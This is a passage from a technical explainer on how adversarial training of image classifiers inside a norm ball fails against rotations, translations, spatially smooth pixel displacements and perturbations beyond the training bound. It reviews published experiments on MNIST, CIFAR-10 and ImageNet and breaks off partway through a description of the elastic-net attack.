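# Where norm-bounded robust training stops protecting: rotations, translations, larger perturbations and few-pixel attacks

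## What training inside a norm ball promises

An image classifier, today almost always a neural network, takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label such as "cat" or "7". Researchers have known since about 2013 that an attacker can make a classifier return a wrong label by adding a pattern too faint for a person to notice. The standard remedy is adversarial training. During training, an attack program alters each picture in the most damaging way it can find, and the network learns to label the altered picture correctly. The altered picture must stay close to the original, which nearly always means inside a ball of fixed radius around it, with distance measured by a mathematical norm.

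Adversarial training works inside the norm ball. At the bound most researchers use, an ordinary network's accuracy falls to zero under attack, while the best adversarially trained networks still label about three in four test pictures correctly. But the protection often fails outside the ball, where many harmless-looking changes lie, such as rotating the picture a few degrees, sliding it by a few pixels, adding a pattern somewhat stronger than the ones in training, or changing a handful of pixels by a lot.

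### Attackers, distances and balls

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed so that a classifier mislabels it, even though a person would still give it the original label. If the change turns a 3 into something people read as an 8, a classifier that answers "8" is correct, so the input is not an adversarial example.

A threat model specifies what changes an attacker may make to an input and what the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model, including its gradients, which describe how the loss (a measure of how wrong the answer is) would respond to a slight change in each pixel. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither weights nor gradients, and must either query the model and observe its answers or build adversarial examples on another network and hope they transfer to the target model.

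To measure the size of a change, subtract the original picture from the altered one, which leaves one number per pixel (three per pixel in a colour picture). There are four common ways to boil those numbers down to a distance:

- ℓ∞ distance: the largest single change, whatever happens elsewhere.
- ℓ2 distance: the Euclidean length, that is, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- ℓ1 distance: the sum of the absolute changes.
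- Hamming distance, or ℓ0: the number of pixels or input coordinates that changed, whatever the size of each change. Strictly speaking this is not a norm, since doubling every change leaves it where it was.

A norm ball is the set of all inputs within a distance ε of the original. In the ℓ∞ norm, this ball is a cube, because each pixel can change independently by up to ε in either direction. Two datasets recur in this literature. MNIST consists of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, and the usual ε is 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). CIFAR-10 consists of small colour photographs in ten classes, and the usual ε is written as 8/255, meaning 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale of ordinary image files, or about 3% of the range.

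### The objective, one attack step and one training step

The form of adversarial training that most later work builds on comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They state the goal as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta} \rho(\theta), \qquad \rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

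Here x is a picture, y its correct label, θ the network's weights, L the loss and S the set of changes the attacker may make. In the inner maximization, the attacker finds the change in S that raises the loss most. In the outer minimization, the trainer chooses weights that keep the loss from that worst change low, on average over the data. The formula doesn't require S to be a norm ball, but Mądry and colleagues used the ℓ∞ ball in their experiments.

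Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so they approximate it with projected gradient descent, or PGD. (The name is a little confusing, since the attack climbs the loss.) One step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

where α is the step size and Π stands for projection back into the allowed set. Take the CIFAR-10 settings, a step of 2 and an ε of 8, and consider one coordinate whose original value is 100. The attack starts at a random point in the ball, say at 105. If the gradient there is positive, raising this value would raise the loss, so the step takes it to 107. The size of the gradient plays no part, only its sign, and every coordinate with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly 2 in one direction or the other. Suppose the sign stays positive. The next step would give 109, but the ball ends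 at 108, so the projection sets the value to 108. The projection also keeps values in the legal pixel range, as Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, spell out: a coordinate that began at 3 can move between 0 and 11 and not down to −5.

Each training step runs this attack on a batch of pictures before updating the weights. Each picture gets a random start inside its ball and seven PGD steps while the weights stay fixed. The program then computes the gradient of the loss on the altered pictures, using their original labels, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that loss. When a picture comes up again, the attack begins from a new random start against the updated network. The seven PGD steps add seven forward and backward passes to each update, so training takes about eight times as much computation as normal.

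Mądry and colleagues rely on experiments to argue that training on the attacked pictures reduces the worst-case loss. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient at those pictures would be a valid descent direction for that loss if the networks were continuously differentiable and PGD found exact maxima, but they concede that neither condition holds. In their experiments, the adversarial loss fell steadily during training. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball around each of several test pictures and found many separate local maxima with very similar loss values. They therefore conjecture that no attack that relies on gradients alone will do much better than PGD. The conjecture is about how hard better maxima are to find, and they acknowledge that isolated higher ones could exist.

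Robustness depended a good deal on the strength of the attack used in training. Networks trained with a single large step (the "fast gradient sign method", FGSM) instead of PGD overfitted to the narrow family of pictures that this step produces and had no robustness to PGD at the larger bounds. Network size also mattered. Small networks trained with PGD sometimes assigned every picture to the same class.

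### Robust accuracy, then and now

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and bound. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues scored 98.8% on clean digits and 89.3% under their strongest white-box attack, PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts. The same architecture after normal training fell to 6.4% under a single gradient step. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 out of 255, their adversarially trained network scored 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. Attacks transferred from an independently trained copy of the network lowered its accuracy only to 64.2%.

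These figures are historical, and they are only upper limits on the networks' robustness. Robust accuracy is the share of pictures on which a particular attack failed, so a better attack can only lower it. If the testers had stopped at 40 steps and one start, they would have measured 93.2% for the MNIST network.

Sometimes the error is far larger, usually because of gradient masking: adversarial examples still exist, but following the model's gradients no longer leads to them, so the model looks more robust than it is. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists signs that a model is free of masking, including that many-step attacks beat one-step attacks and that attacks using gradients beat those that don't. The CIFAR-10 network of 2017 meets the many-step test, since its accuracy is 56.1% after one step and 45.8% after twenty. A later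 defence, "Ensemble everything everywhere", is an example of masking. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) traced its apparent strength to randomness and averaging inside the model. They adapted their attacks to these features and cut its CIFAR-10 robust accuracy from 62% to 11% at the same 8/255.

Because of episodes like this, most researchers now test with AutoAttack, a fixed suite of attacks with no settings to tune. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes it as a combination of two improved versions of PGD, an attack called FAB and the gradient-free Square Attack. RobustBench, the public leaderboard for such tests, lists a CIFAR-10 model from the 2017 work at 44.04% under AutoAttack. That is close to what Mądry and colleagues had measured themselves, whereas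 many later figures did not hold up.

Robust accuracy has since risen considerably. As of April 2026, the top entry on RobustBench at 8/255 was a very wide convolutional network from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. It reached 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy after training with 300 million additional synthetic images. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, report 74.97% robust and 95.76% clean accuracy for a large vision transformer, a network type that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Their robust accuracy appears to be the highest published for an adversarially trained model without randomness, though it comes from their own AutoAttack run and not from the leaderboard. Training methods that use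 less compute have also improved. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* is one of several works on such methods. In its 2026 experiments, a small network reached 50.45% robust accuracy, above the 2017 result, with a fraction of the compute that multi-step training needs.

Two papers report higher figures, but neither should count as the record yet. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives 75.28% for MeanSparse, which modifies the Bartoldson network after training, but RobustBench has since cut its figure to 73.10% because of a better attack. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) report 76.63% for a network of coupled oscillating units trained without adversarial examples. Their network starts from random internal states, they had to test it with a different version of AutoAttack, and they say the leaderboard figures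 are context and not a matched comparison. RobustBench excludes models that use randomness at test time because, as Huang and colleagues explain, adaptive attacks have frequently broken them. The oscillator result may well hold up, but it needs to be tested with the kind of outside attack that Zhang and colleagues mounted.

Robust training also reduces clean accuracy. The 98 robust CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel examined at this bound averaged 87.49%, about 7.6 points below what the same or similar architectures reach with normal training.

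### What a low loss guarantees

If training makes ρ(θ) small, few pictures can have an adversarial example in S. With the usual cross-entropy loss, L is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. If the worst loss over S is below ln 2, about 0.69, the correct label gets more than half of the probability for every change in S, so the network makes no error on that picture within the set. Because ρ is the average of these worst losses, and losses are never negative, the share of pictures with at least one error in S is at most ρ divided by 0.69. A ρ of 0.07 would mean that at most about one picture in ten has an adversarial example within the ball.

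This guarantee is strong in one respect, because any method of picking a change from S will fail, including methods that nobody has invented. In this sense, Mądry and colleagues are right to speak in their abstract of a security guarantee against any adversary.

In practice, training achieves something weaker, even inside the ball. Trainers minimise the loss that PGD reaches, which can be lower than the true inner maximum. They also minimise it only on training pictures, although the guarantee should cover new ones. Huang and colleagues describe a familiar failure called "robust overfitting", in which robustness on test pictures declines while the training loss keeps falling. A certificate, which is a proof that no change in the set can alter a given prediction, requires separate methods.

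Training gives no guarantee, weak or strong, for changes outside S, because the objective contains no term for them. A picture just beyond the ball around x affects training only if it falls into the ball around another training picture, so two networks with the same ρ can behave quite differently there. Some protection may extend beyond the ball, but this has to be tested by experiment. In the 2017 experiments, accuracy on MNIST dropped sharply soon after ε passed 0.3.

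Mądry and colleagues wanted S, the set of allowed perturbations, to capture perceptual similarity. They took the ℓ∞ ball as a natural first choice and added that "more comprehensive notions of perceptual similarity are an important direction for future research". The ball leaves out many changes that look small to people, such as slight rotations and translations, because they can change individual pixel values by a large amount.

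### Three changes to one small picture

For example, suppose an MNIST-sized picture, 28 by 28 pixels with values from 0 to 1, shows a "1" as a white vertical stroke on black, 20 pixels high and one pixel wide. A person would still read a 1 after any of three changes. The first is noise that moves every pixel by 0.3, upwards for black pixels and downwards for white ones. The second shifts the stroke sideways by one pixel, which turns 20 white pixels black and 20 black pixels white. The third turns a single black pixel white.

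| Change | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | ℓ0 | In the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of 0.3 on every pixel | 0.3 | 8.4 | 235.2 | 784 | Yes |
| Stroke shifted by one pixel | 1 | about 6.3 | 40 | 40 | No |
| One black pixel turned white | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |

The ℓ2 distance is 0.3 times the square root of 784 for the noise and the square root of 40 for the shift. The noise is the largest of the three changes in ℓ2, more than eight times the size of the single-pixel change, and it is also the largest by a wide margin in ℓ1 and ℓ0. Yet only the noise lies in the training ball, because ℓ∞ distance measures the largest change to any one pixel, regardless of how many pixels change. The ball therefore includes noise over the entire picture but excludes a single white dot.

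The same thing happens on CIFAR-10. The longest change inside the 8/255 ball moves all 3,072 coordinates by the full amount and has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. Turning one pixel from black to white has almost the same length, about 1.73, but changes each of the three colour channels by about thirty times the bound.

A bigger radius does not solve this. To include the shifted stroke, the ℓ∞ ball would need ε = 1, and a ball of that radius contains every possible picture, including all the other digits. An ℓ2 ball handles the white dot better, since it needs only a radius of 1 to include it. But it needs a radius of about 6.3 to include the shift. Deleting the stroke changes only 20 pixels and has an ℓ2 norm of about 4.5, so the blank picture is closer to the original than the same digit moved one pixel to the left. To make a network withstand the shift, one has to add shifts to S explicitly,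 rather than by enlarging the ball, and several groups have since retrained networks on wider sets of that kind.

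## Attack experiments with rotations and translations

Sliding or turning a picture slightly takes it out of the ℓ∞ ball used in training, and only experiments can show whether the trained model then gets it wrong. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues tested this in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017, revised 2019). They used networks very similar to those in the 2017 paper by Mądry and colleagues, which three of the five researchers had also worked on. For each test picture they ran a spatial attack, a search for a small rotation and translation that makes the network err.

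### Three parameters and three searches

The attack has only three parameters: an angle θ, a horizontal shift δu and a vertical shift δv. The program rotates the picture about its centre and then shifts it, so that the pixel at position (u, v), counted from the centre, moves to

$$u' = u\cos\theta - v\sin\theta + \delta u, \qquad v' = u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta + \delta v$$

A rotation by 30 degrees moves the pixel at (10, 0), ten places to the right of the centre, to (8.66, 5), and a shift of 3 pixels along u then moves it to (11.66, 5). Most new positions are fractional, so the program uses bilinear interpolation to compute values between pixels as a weighted average of the four nearest pixels. The value at (11.66, 5) is 34% of the pixel at (11, 5) plus 66% of the pixel at (12, 5). The other two neighbours get no weight because the second coordinate is a whole number.

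Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction and shifts of up to roughly 10% of the image size, which is 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels on ImageNet. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, which they used at 299 by 299 pixels. They filled any part of the frame left empty by the movement with black.

They searched these settings in three ways. The gradient search runs PGD on the angle and the two shifts instead of the pixel values, which is possible because interpolation gives the loss a gradient with respect to them. It starts from a random setting and takes 200 steps to increase the loss, each a hundredth of the parameter's range. The grid search tries all 775 combinations of five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles, and counts the attack as successful if any of them causes an error. On the small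 pictures, neighbouring grid points are 1.5 pixels or 2 degrees apart. The third search, "worst-of-10", needs the least computation. It draws ten settings at random and keeps the most damaging one.

Grid search is feasible for rotations and translations, which have three parameters in total, but not for an ℓ∞ ball, which has 3,072 dimensions on CIFAR-10. The search comes close to the true worst case, although it can miss a damaging angle between two grid points. Grid search and random sampling are also black-box attacks, because they need only the network's outputs.

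### Standard and ℓ∞-trained networks under the grid

The table gives the accuracy Engstrom and colleagues measured for standard-trained and ℓ∞-trained networks. The last three columns show accuracy under the grid search.

| Network | Clean | One random setting | Translations only | Rotations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.31% | 94.23% | 89.80% | 70.98% | 26.02% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞-trained | 98.65% | 88.02% | 34.13% | 72.03% | 1.20% |
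| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.62% | 60.93% | 66.17% | 24.71% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞-trained | 80.21% | 58.33% | 59.02% | 20.98% | 6.02% |

Neither ℓ∞-trained network withstands the attack. On MNIST, ℓ∞ training made the network much more vulnerable, entirely because of translations. The two MNIST networks perform about equally under rotations alone, but under translations alone, of up to 3 pixels, the standard network keeps 89.80% accuracy and the ℓ∞-trained one 34.13%.

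On CIFAR-10, the ℓ∞-trained network does slightly better against the full attack, but it's hard to conclude much from this. The network does worse under translations alone and rotations alone, mostly because its accuracy on clean images is 12 points lower, and it moves ahead only when both networks misclassify more than 90% of images.

Engstrom and colleagues report ImageNet results only for networks without ℓ∞ training, so their experiment doesn't show how ℓ∞ training would perform at that scale. The grid search lowered the standard network's accuracy from 75.96% to 31.42%, so larger photographs don't remove the problem.

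A single random rotation and shift, not chosen by an attacker, lowered the standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by more than 30 points and the ℓ∞-trained network's by more than 20.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, repeated the exhaustive search with the same limits on 1,000 test images per dataset. Judging by their averages, ℓ∞-trained networks kept about 0.2% accuracy on MNIST and about 9% on CIFAR-10 (where they trained at 4/255, half the usual bound). Their standard networks kept 0.0% and 5.9%. These results replicate both the near-total failure of ℓ∞-trained networks and their small, doubtful advantage over standard networks on CIFAR-10.

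The harm on MNIST does not show up again, but it hardly could, because their standard network already had no accuracy under attack. The standard MNIST network of Engstrom and colleagues may have been unusually tolerant of shifts, because it ended in a layer that averages each filter's response over all positions, which discards much of the information about where the digit is. Their description doesn't make clear whether the ℓ∞-trained network ended the same way, so architecture could explain part of the gap between 89.80% and 34.13%. However, Tramèr and Boneh prove that the two kinds of robustness unavoidably conflict in a simplified classification task, which makes some real harm from ℓ∞ training more plausible.

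### Gradient search ranks the networks wrongly

Inside the ℓ∞ ball, PGD finds nearly the worst change that anyone has managed to find. With rotations and shifts it does badly. The accuracies under the three searches were:

| Network | Gradient search | Worst of 10 random | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 79.84% | 73.32% | 26.02% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞-trained | 81.23% | 51.18% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 62.69% | 20.13% | 2.80% |
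| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞-trained | 33.24% | 19.38% | 6.02% |

Ten random guesses lower accuracy more than 200 gradient steps in every row. The ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network keeps 33.24% accuracy under the gradient search but only 6.02% under the grid search. For the ℓ∞-trained MNIST network, the figures are 81.23% and 1.20%. A tester who relied on gradients would also rank the standard and ℓ∞-trained networks in the wrong order on both datasets. On MNIST, the ℓ∞-trained network would appear slightly more robust than the standard one, when it is much less robust. On CIFAR-10, it would appear far less robust, when it is marginally more robust.

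To find out why, Engstrom and colleagues took a few pictures from each dataset and plotted the loss against the rotation angle and the left-right shift. The surface has many separate peaks, many of them low. A gradient search climbs the peak nearest its starting point and stops there, often at a rotation and shift where the network still classifies the picture correctly. On MNIST there are fewer peaks, but large parts of the surface are flat, so the gradient gives the search little direction. A network can also misclassify a picture at one angle, classify it correctly at a slightly larger one, and misclassify it again further on.

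In pixel space, by contrast, Mądry and colleagues found that it mattered little which peak a PGD run reached. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that peaks are such an obstacle for rotations and translations because the search space has so few dimensions. The problem resembles gradient masking, but no defence causes it, since standard networks show it too.

On MNIST, the ℓ∞-trained network misclassifies about 12% of digits under one random setting of rotation and translation, but nearly 99% of digits under at least one of the 775 settings. If every digit were equally fragile, 0.88 to the tenth power, or 28%, would be classified correctly under all ten of ten independent random settings. The actual figure is 51%, so bad settings are common for some digits and rare for others, and a gradient search or a handful of guesses will miss the rare ones.

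This is a problem for adversarial training, which needs a fast attack that comes close to the worst case. For rotations and translations, the fast attack is unreliable, and the reliable one needs hundreds of passes through the network for each picture.

### Black borders, cropping and combined attacks

Rotating or shifting a picture cuts off some of its edge, so the networks might fail because part of the object is missing. To test this, Engstrom and colleagues trained new networks on pictures with a black border wide enough that no transformation cut off any of the original. Missing content can't explain the whole failure, because the grid attack still reduced the standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 6.55%, compared with 2.80% without the border. On ImageNet, accuracy under attack fell to 15.38%, about half of what it was without the border.

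Losing the part of the image that moves out of frame may matter for translations on CIFAR-10, though. Under translations alone, the standard network's accuracy was 83.38% with the border and 66.17% without it. But a network trained without the usual random crops hardly benefited (47.94% with the border, 46.07% without), so the improvement seems to depend on both what the frame cuts off and how the border interacts with training.

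They left an ℓ∞-trained network out of this control but included one when they replaced the black fill with a mirror image of the picture's edge. Under the grid with mirrored edges, the ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network scored 12.89% and the standard one 5.37%. With black fill, the ℓ∞-trained network scored 7.20% and the standard one 8.08%. This reverses the order in the main results, even though the set-up should have been the same. Whether ℓ∞ training helps a little on CIFAR-10 therefore depends on details such as how the corners are filled.

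An attacker can also rotate a picture and add ℓ∞ noise to it. Engstrom and colleagues ran PGD at several values of ε, alone and combined with either random transformations or the full grid, and found that the losses in accuracy roughly add up. If the two attacks exploited the same weakness, they would mostly succeed on the same pictures, and the combined loss would be smaller. The researchers take the additive pattern as evidence that the two kinds of robustness are largely independent.

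For a stricter comparison, Tramèr and Boneh made the attacker divide a fixed total between the two kinds of attack. The attacker picks a fraction β, uses at most that fraction of the permitted rotation and shift, and limits the noise to the remaining 1 − β of ε. They tested this on networks they had trained on both kinds of attack. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 65.7% when the attacker had to choose one kind for each picture and 56.0% when the attacker could mix them. On MNIST, it fell from 83.8% to 62.6%. A partial rotation with weaker noise can therefore succeed where neither attack does at full strength. Mixing ℓ∞ noise with ℓ1 noise helped the attacker much less, lowering accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 61.1% to 58.0%.

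### Is 30 degrees small?

An adversarial change doesn't have to be invisible, as long as a person would still give the picture the same label. People do recognise a tilted dog, so a rotated picture can count as an adversarial example even though anyone can see that it has turned by 30 degrees. Still, 30 degrees stretches the word "small" in the claim that small rotations break these networks. Engstrom and colleagues chose their limits to keep the pictures visually similar to the originals, but they report no test with human viewers.

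The translation-only results avoid the problem. On MNIST they are enough by themselves, since shifting a digit by at most 3 pixels reduces the ℓ∞-trained network's accuracy to 34.13%. The frame cuts off little of the digit, because a digit 20 pixels tall, centred in a 28-pixel frame, has four black rows above and four below. A person could still easily label the digit after a 3-pixel shift.

The objection partly holds on CIFAR-10. Under translations alone, the ℓ∞-trained network labels 59.02% of the pictures correctly, about 74% of its accuracy on clean pictures, and the standard network keeps about 71% of its own. These losses are substantial, and ℓ∞ training did almost nothing to prevent them, but they are far from total failure. Accuracy falls to single digits only when rotation is included, and Engstrom and colleagues give no accuracy figures for a tighter limit such as 10 degrees. However,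 networks that they retrained on transformed pictures, with a vote over several random transformations, scored about 82% under the same grid, so the rotated pictures evidently still contain enough information to identify the object.

Shifts alone still reduce the accuracy of newer architectures. In *Alias-Free ViT* (2025), two baseline models lost 25% and 14% of their accuracy under the worst shift of up to six pixels, even though the shifts wrap around the frame and no part of the image is lost. These results do not concern ℓ∞ training.

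One can also drop the fixed limit and ask how small a transformation can be and still change the label. Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Manitest*, did this before ℓ∞ training in its present form existed, and Engstrom and colleagues credit them with the first observation that small rotations and translations fool neural networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their score for a classifier f on a picture I is

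$$\Delta_{\mathcal{T}}(I; f) = \min_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}} \frac{d(e, \tau)}{\|I\|} \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(I_\tau) \neq f(I)$$

where 𝒯 is a family of transformations, e is the one that changes nothing, I_τ is the transformed picture and ‖I‖ is the picture's own ℓ2 length. The distance d needs some care. Plain ℓ2 distance is useless, because once an object has moved far enough to stop overlapping its old position, moving it further adds nothing. Fawzi and Frossard instead follow the picture as it gradually turns and slides, add up the small ℓ2 changes along the way, and take the shortest such path. A higher score means a more tolerant classifier.

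For combinations of shift, rotation and scaling on MNIST, a small convolutional network (which slides the same filters over the whole picture) had an average score of 1.5, and a linear classifier 0.6. Scores on CIFAR-10 were generally much lower, though they rose with the depth of the network. Even for the best of three networks, Fawzi and Frossard could hardly see the changes that flipped the labels of pictures with average or lower tolerance. This network was weak by later standards, with an error rate of 22.7% on clean pictures, and only Fawzi and Frossard judged how visible the changes were.

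Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, extend the idea to ImageNet. An exhaustive path search is too slow there, so they follow the gradient, keeping only the part that a geometric transformation can produce. In one example, an older network classifies a horse as a basset hound after a change they call imperceptible. Engstrom and colleagues doubt that a gradient method gets close to the smallest transformation, because the loss surface is so uneven. This hardly matters for the dispute about size, since any fooling transformation the method finds does fool the network, and if it misses a smaller one, the network is more fragile than the score indicates.

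### Smooth displacement of single pixels

A rotation moves all pixels according to one rule. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, let every pixel move separately and require only that neighbours move in much the same way. In their attack, stAdv, each pixel i of the new picture has a displacement (Δu, Δv) that tells the program where in the original to fetch its value, again with bilinear interpolation. The collection of these displacements is the flow field f, and the attack looks for the field that minimises

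$$\mathcal{L}_{adv}(x, f) + \tau\,\mathcal{L}_{flow}(f), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{flow}(f) = \sum_{p}\sum_{q \in \mathcal{N}(p)} \sqrt{\left(\Delta u^{(p)} - \Delta u^{(q)}\right)^2 + \left(\Delta v^{(p)} - \Delta v^{(q)}\right)^2}$$

The first term falls to zero once the network ranks the attacker's chosen wrong class above all others. The second penalises differences in movement between each pixel p and its neighbours q, with a weight τ of 0.05 in the main experiments. If the whole picture slides by one pixel, this penalty is zero because every pixel moves the same way, but the ℓ∞ distance may reach its maximum. The attack therefore places little or no penalty on some changes that fall far outside the norm ball.

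stAdv succeeded on at least 98.8% of attempts against standard networks on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The changes were much harder to see than a 30-degree turn. Xiao and colleagues showed pairs of ImageNet-style photographs, one original and one altered, to 93 people for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. The viewers picked the altered one 47% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. These photographs were 299 by 299 pixels, so the result may not hold for the much smaller images in the other experiments.

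stAdv succeeded in 28% to 50% of attempts against PGD-trained networks, while two attacks that alter pixel values within the training bound succeeded in 1% to 23%, so spatial changes evidently get past ℓ∞ training more often. But these figures probably understate the danger, since Xiao and colleagues seem to have generated the pictures using undefended networks and then tested them on the defended ones. One of their pixel-value attacks succeeded in only 14% of attempts against a wide PGD-trained network at the CIFAR-10 bound, whereas Mądry and colleagues, who attacked a similar network directly, caused errors on more than half of the pictures.

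A direct attack is far more damaging. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, ran 20 steps of stAdv against a CIFAR-10 network they had trained in an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255. The network labelled 85.53% of clean images correctly and 50.98% under ℓ∞ attack, but only 6.34% under stAdv. A network they trained in an ℓ2 ball labelled just 0.79% correctly under stAdv.

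They raised the ℓ∞-trained network's accuracy against stAdv to 42.25%, without training it on any spatial attack, by adding a penalty for changes in its output under strong random noise. The penalty lowered ℓ∞ robustness by about ten points and clean accuracy by more than seven.

The networks of Dai and colleagues have much lower robust accuracy than the best current ones, which reach 74 or 75% at the same bound. Nobody seems to have published results for those stronger networks on the grid of rotations and translations, so it is unknown whether the extra data and size that raised their ℓ∞ robustness also made them more tolerant of rotated images.

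## Perturbations larger than the training bound: attacks and human labels

An attacker can exceed the training bound slightly, by changing every pixel a little more than the training attack did, or by a large amount on a few dozen pixels while leaving the rest nearly untouched. The second kind of change may be harder to see than noise that stays within the bound.

In both cases, a large enough change to the pixel values can alter the label that people would give, and the picture then no longer counts as an adversarial example. Several groups have therefore asked people about the altered pictures. Small rotations mostly avoid this problem.

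### Accuracy just past the bound

Mądry and colleagues show the sharp drop in their MNIST network's accuracy just past 0.3 only as a curve. Later papers measured accuracy for this network and for others trained in the same way. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, combined all their ℓ∞ attacks and measured 88% accuracy at 0.3 and 50% at 0.34. Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, report 15% at 0.4, not far above the 10% that guessing would give.

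The attack size at which accuracy drops sharply depends on the training bound, not on how legible the digits are. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, trained the same architecture at several bounds. Under attacks of size 0.3, the network trained at 0.3 scored 92% and the one trained at 0.2 scored 6%. Under attacks of size 0.4, the network trained at 0.3 fell to 7%, while one trained at 0.4 scored 90%.

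Robust accuracy falls more gradually on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, where raising the attack bound by a third removes most of it. For a CIFAR-10 network trained at 8/255, Shaeiri and colleagues report 53% accuracy at 8/255, 18% at 16/255 and 1% at 32/255, so about a third of the robust accuracy remains when the bound doubles.

Because the MNIST curve is so steep, a comparison of two defences can depend on which ε the tester picks. Schott and colleagues compared their own defence with the network of Mądry and colleagues. At the usual threshold of 0.3, for which the Mądry network had been optimised, their defence looked worse, with 77% accuracy against 88%. But it kept half of its accuracy up to 0.44, and they point out that a threshold of 0.35 would have strongly favoured it.

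### Thresholds inside the MNIST network

The MNIST network is small enough to inspect weight by weight, and Mądry and colleagues did so. Its first layer has 32 filters, but after adversarial training only three of them do anything, and each of the three has a single non-zero weight. A filter of this kind ignores neighbouring pixels. For each pixel value x it computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha x - \beta) = \max(0,\ \alpha x - \beta)$$

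with constants α and β, which means that it returns zero for every pixel below a threshold.

Suppose, for illustration, that α is 1 and β is 0.35. An attacker with an ε of 0.3 can raise a black pixel from 0 to at most 0.3. The filter computes max(0, −0.05), which is 0, the same as for an untouched black pixel. The first layer therefore removes all the noise on the black background, which is most of an MNIST picture. A white pixel can fall from 1 to 0.7, which lowers the filter's output from 0.65 to 0.35, so the stroke gets dimmer but stays visible.

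With an ε of 0.4, the attacker can raise a black pixel to 0.4, and the filter returns 0.05. That signal is small, but hundreds of background pixels can now pass it on at once, in any pattern the attacker chooses, to later layers that received no background noise during training. The protection ends for the whole background at the same value of ε. That these filters cause the sharp drop is an inference, but they would produce a drop of this shape.

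The digit is still recoverable at 0.4. Pixels that began black lie between 0 and 0.4, and pixels that began white lie between 0.6 and 1, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would separate them perfectly. Training at 0.3 does not require the network to put its threshold there.

Schott and colleagues tested thresholding without adversarial training. They binarized each picture before passing it to an ordinary network, setting every pixel below 0.5 to 0 and every other pixel to 1. The median perturbation needed to fool this network was 0.34, the same as for the adversarially trained one, compared with 0.08 for a network with no defence. They conclude that the adversarially trained network performs "not much better than simple input binarization".

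This is a little too strong. At 0.3, the binarized network scored 64% and the adversarially trained one 88%. Binarization is also weak at the grey pixels along the edge of a stroke, where a change of only 0.05 flips a pixel at 0.45 to white. And when Mądry and colleagues built the features they had found into a network by hand, including the thresholds, PGD fooled it on every test picture. Adversarial training evidently does more than set thresholds. Still, a good part of the robustness on MNIST depends on the pixels being nearly all black or white. Photographs have pixels at every level and so lack this gap between black and white, which probably explains the gentler decline on CIFAR-10.

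### The elastic-net attack

After publishing their MNIST network, Mądry and colleagues invited others to attack it, on condition that no pixel changed by more than 0.3. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-Based Adversarial Examples*, dropped that condition. They used the elastic-net attack, which has no limit on the change to any one pixel except that values must stay between black and white. It looks for the picture x that minimises

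$$c\, f(x,t) + \beta\,\|x - x_0\|_1 + \|x - x_0\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to } x \in [0,1]^p$$

$$f(x,t) = \max\left\{\max_{j \neq t} Z_j(x) - Z_t(x),\ -\kappa\right\}$$

Here x₀ is the original picture, p the number of pixels, t the wrong class the attacker wants, and Z_j(x) the network's raw score for class j, before conversion to probabilities. This β is unrelated to the threshold β above. The function f decreases as the wrong class's score rises relative to the others, and stops decreasing once its lead reaches κ, the "confidence". A higher κ makes the example more likely to work on other networks but also changes the picture more. In the untargeted version, the attacker accepts any wrong class. The weight c sets the balance between fooling the network and staying close to the original, and the program searches for a good value in nine rounds of 1,000 steps.

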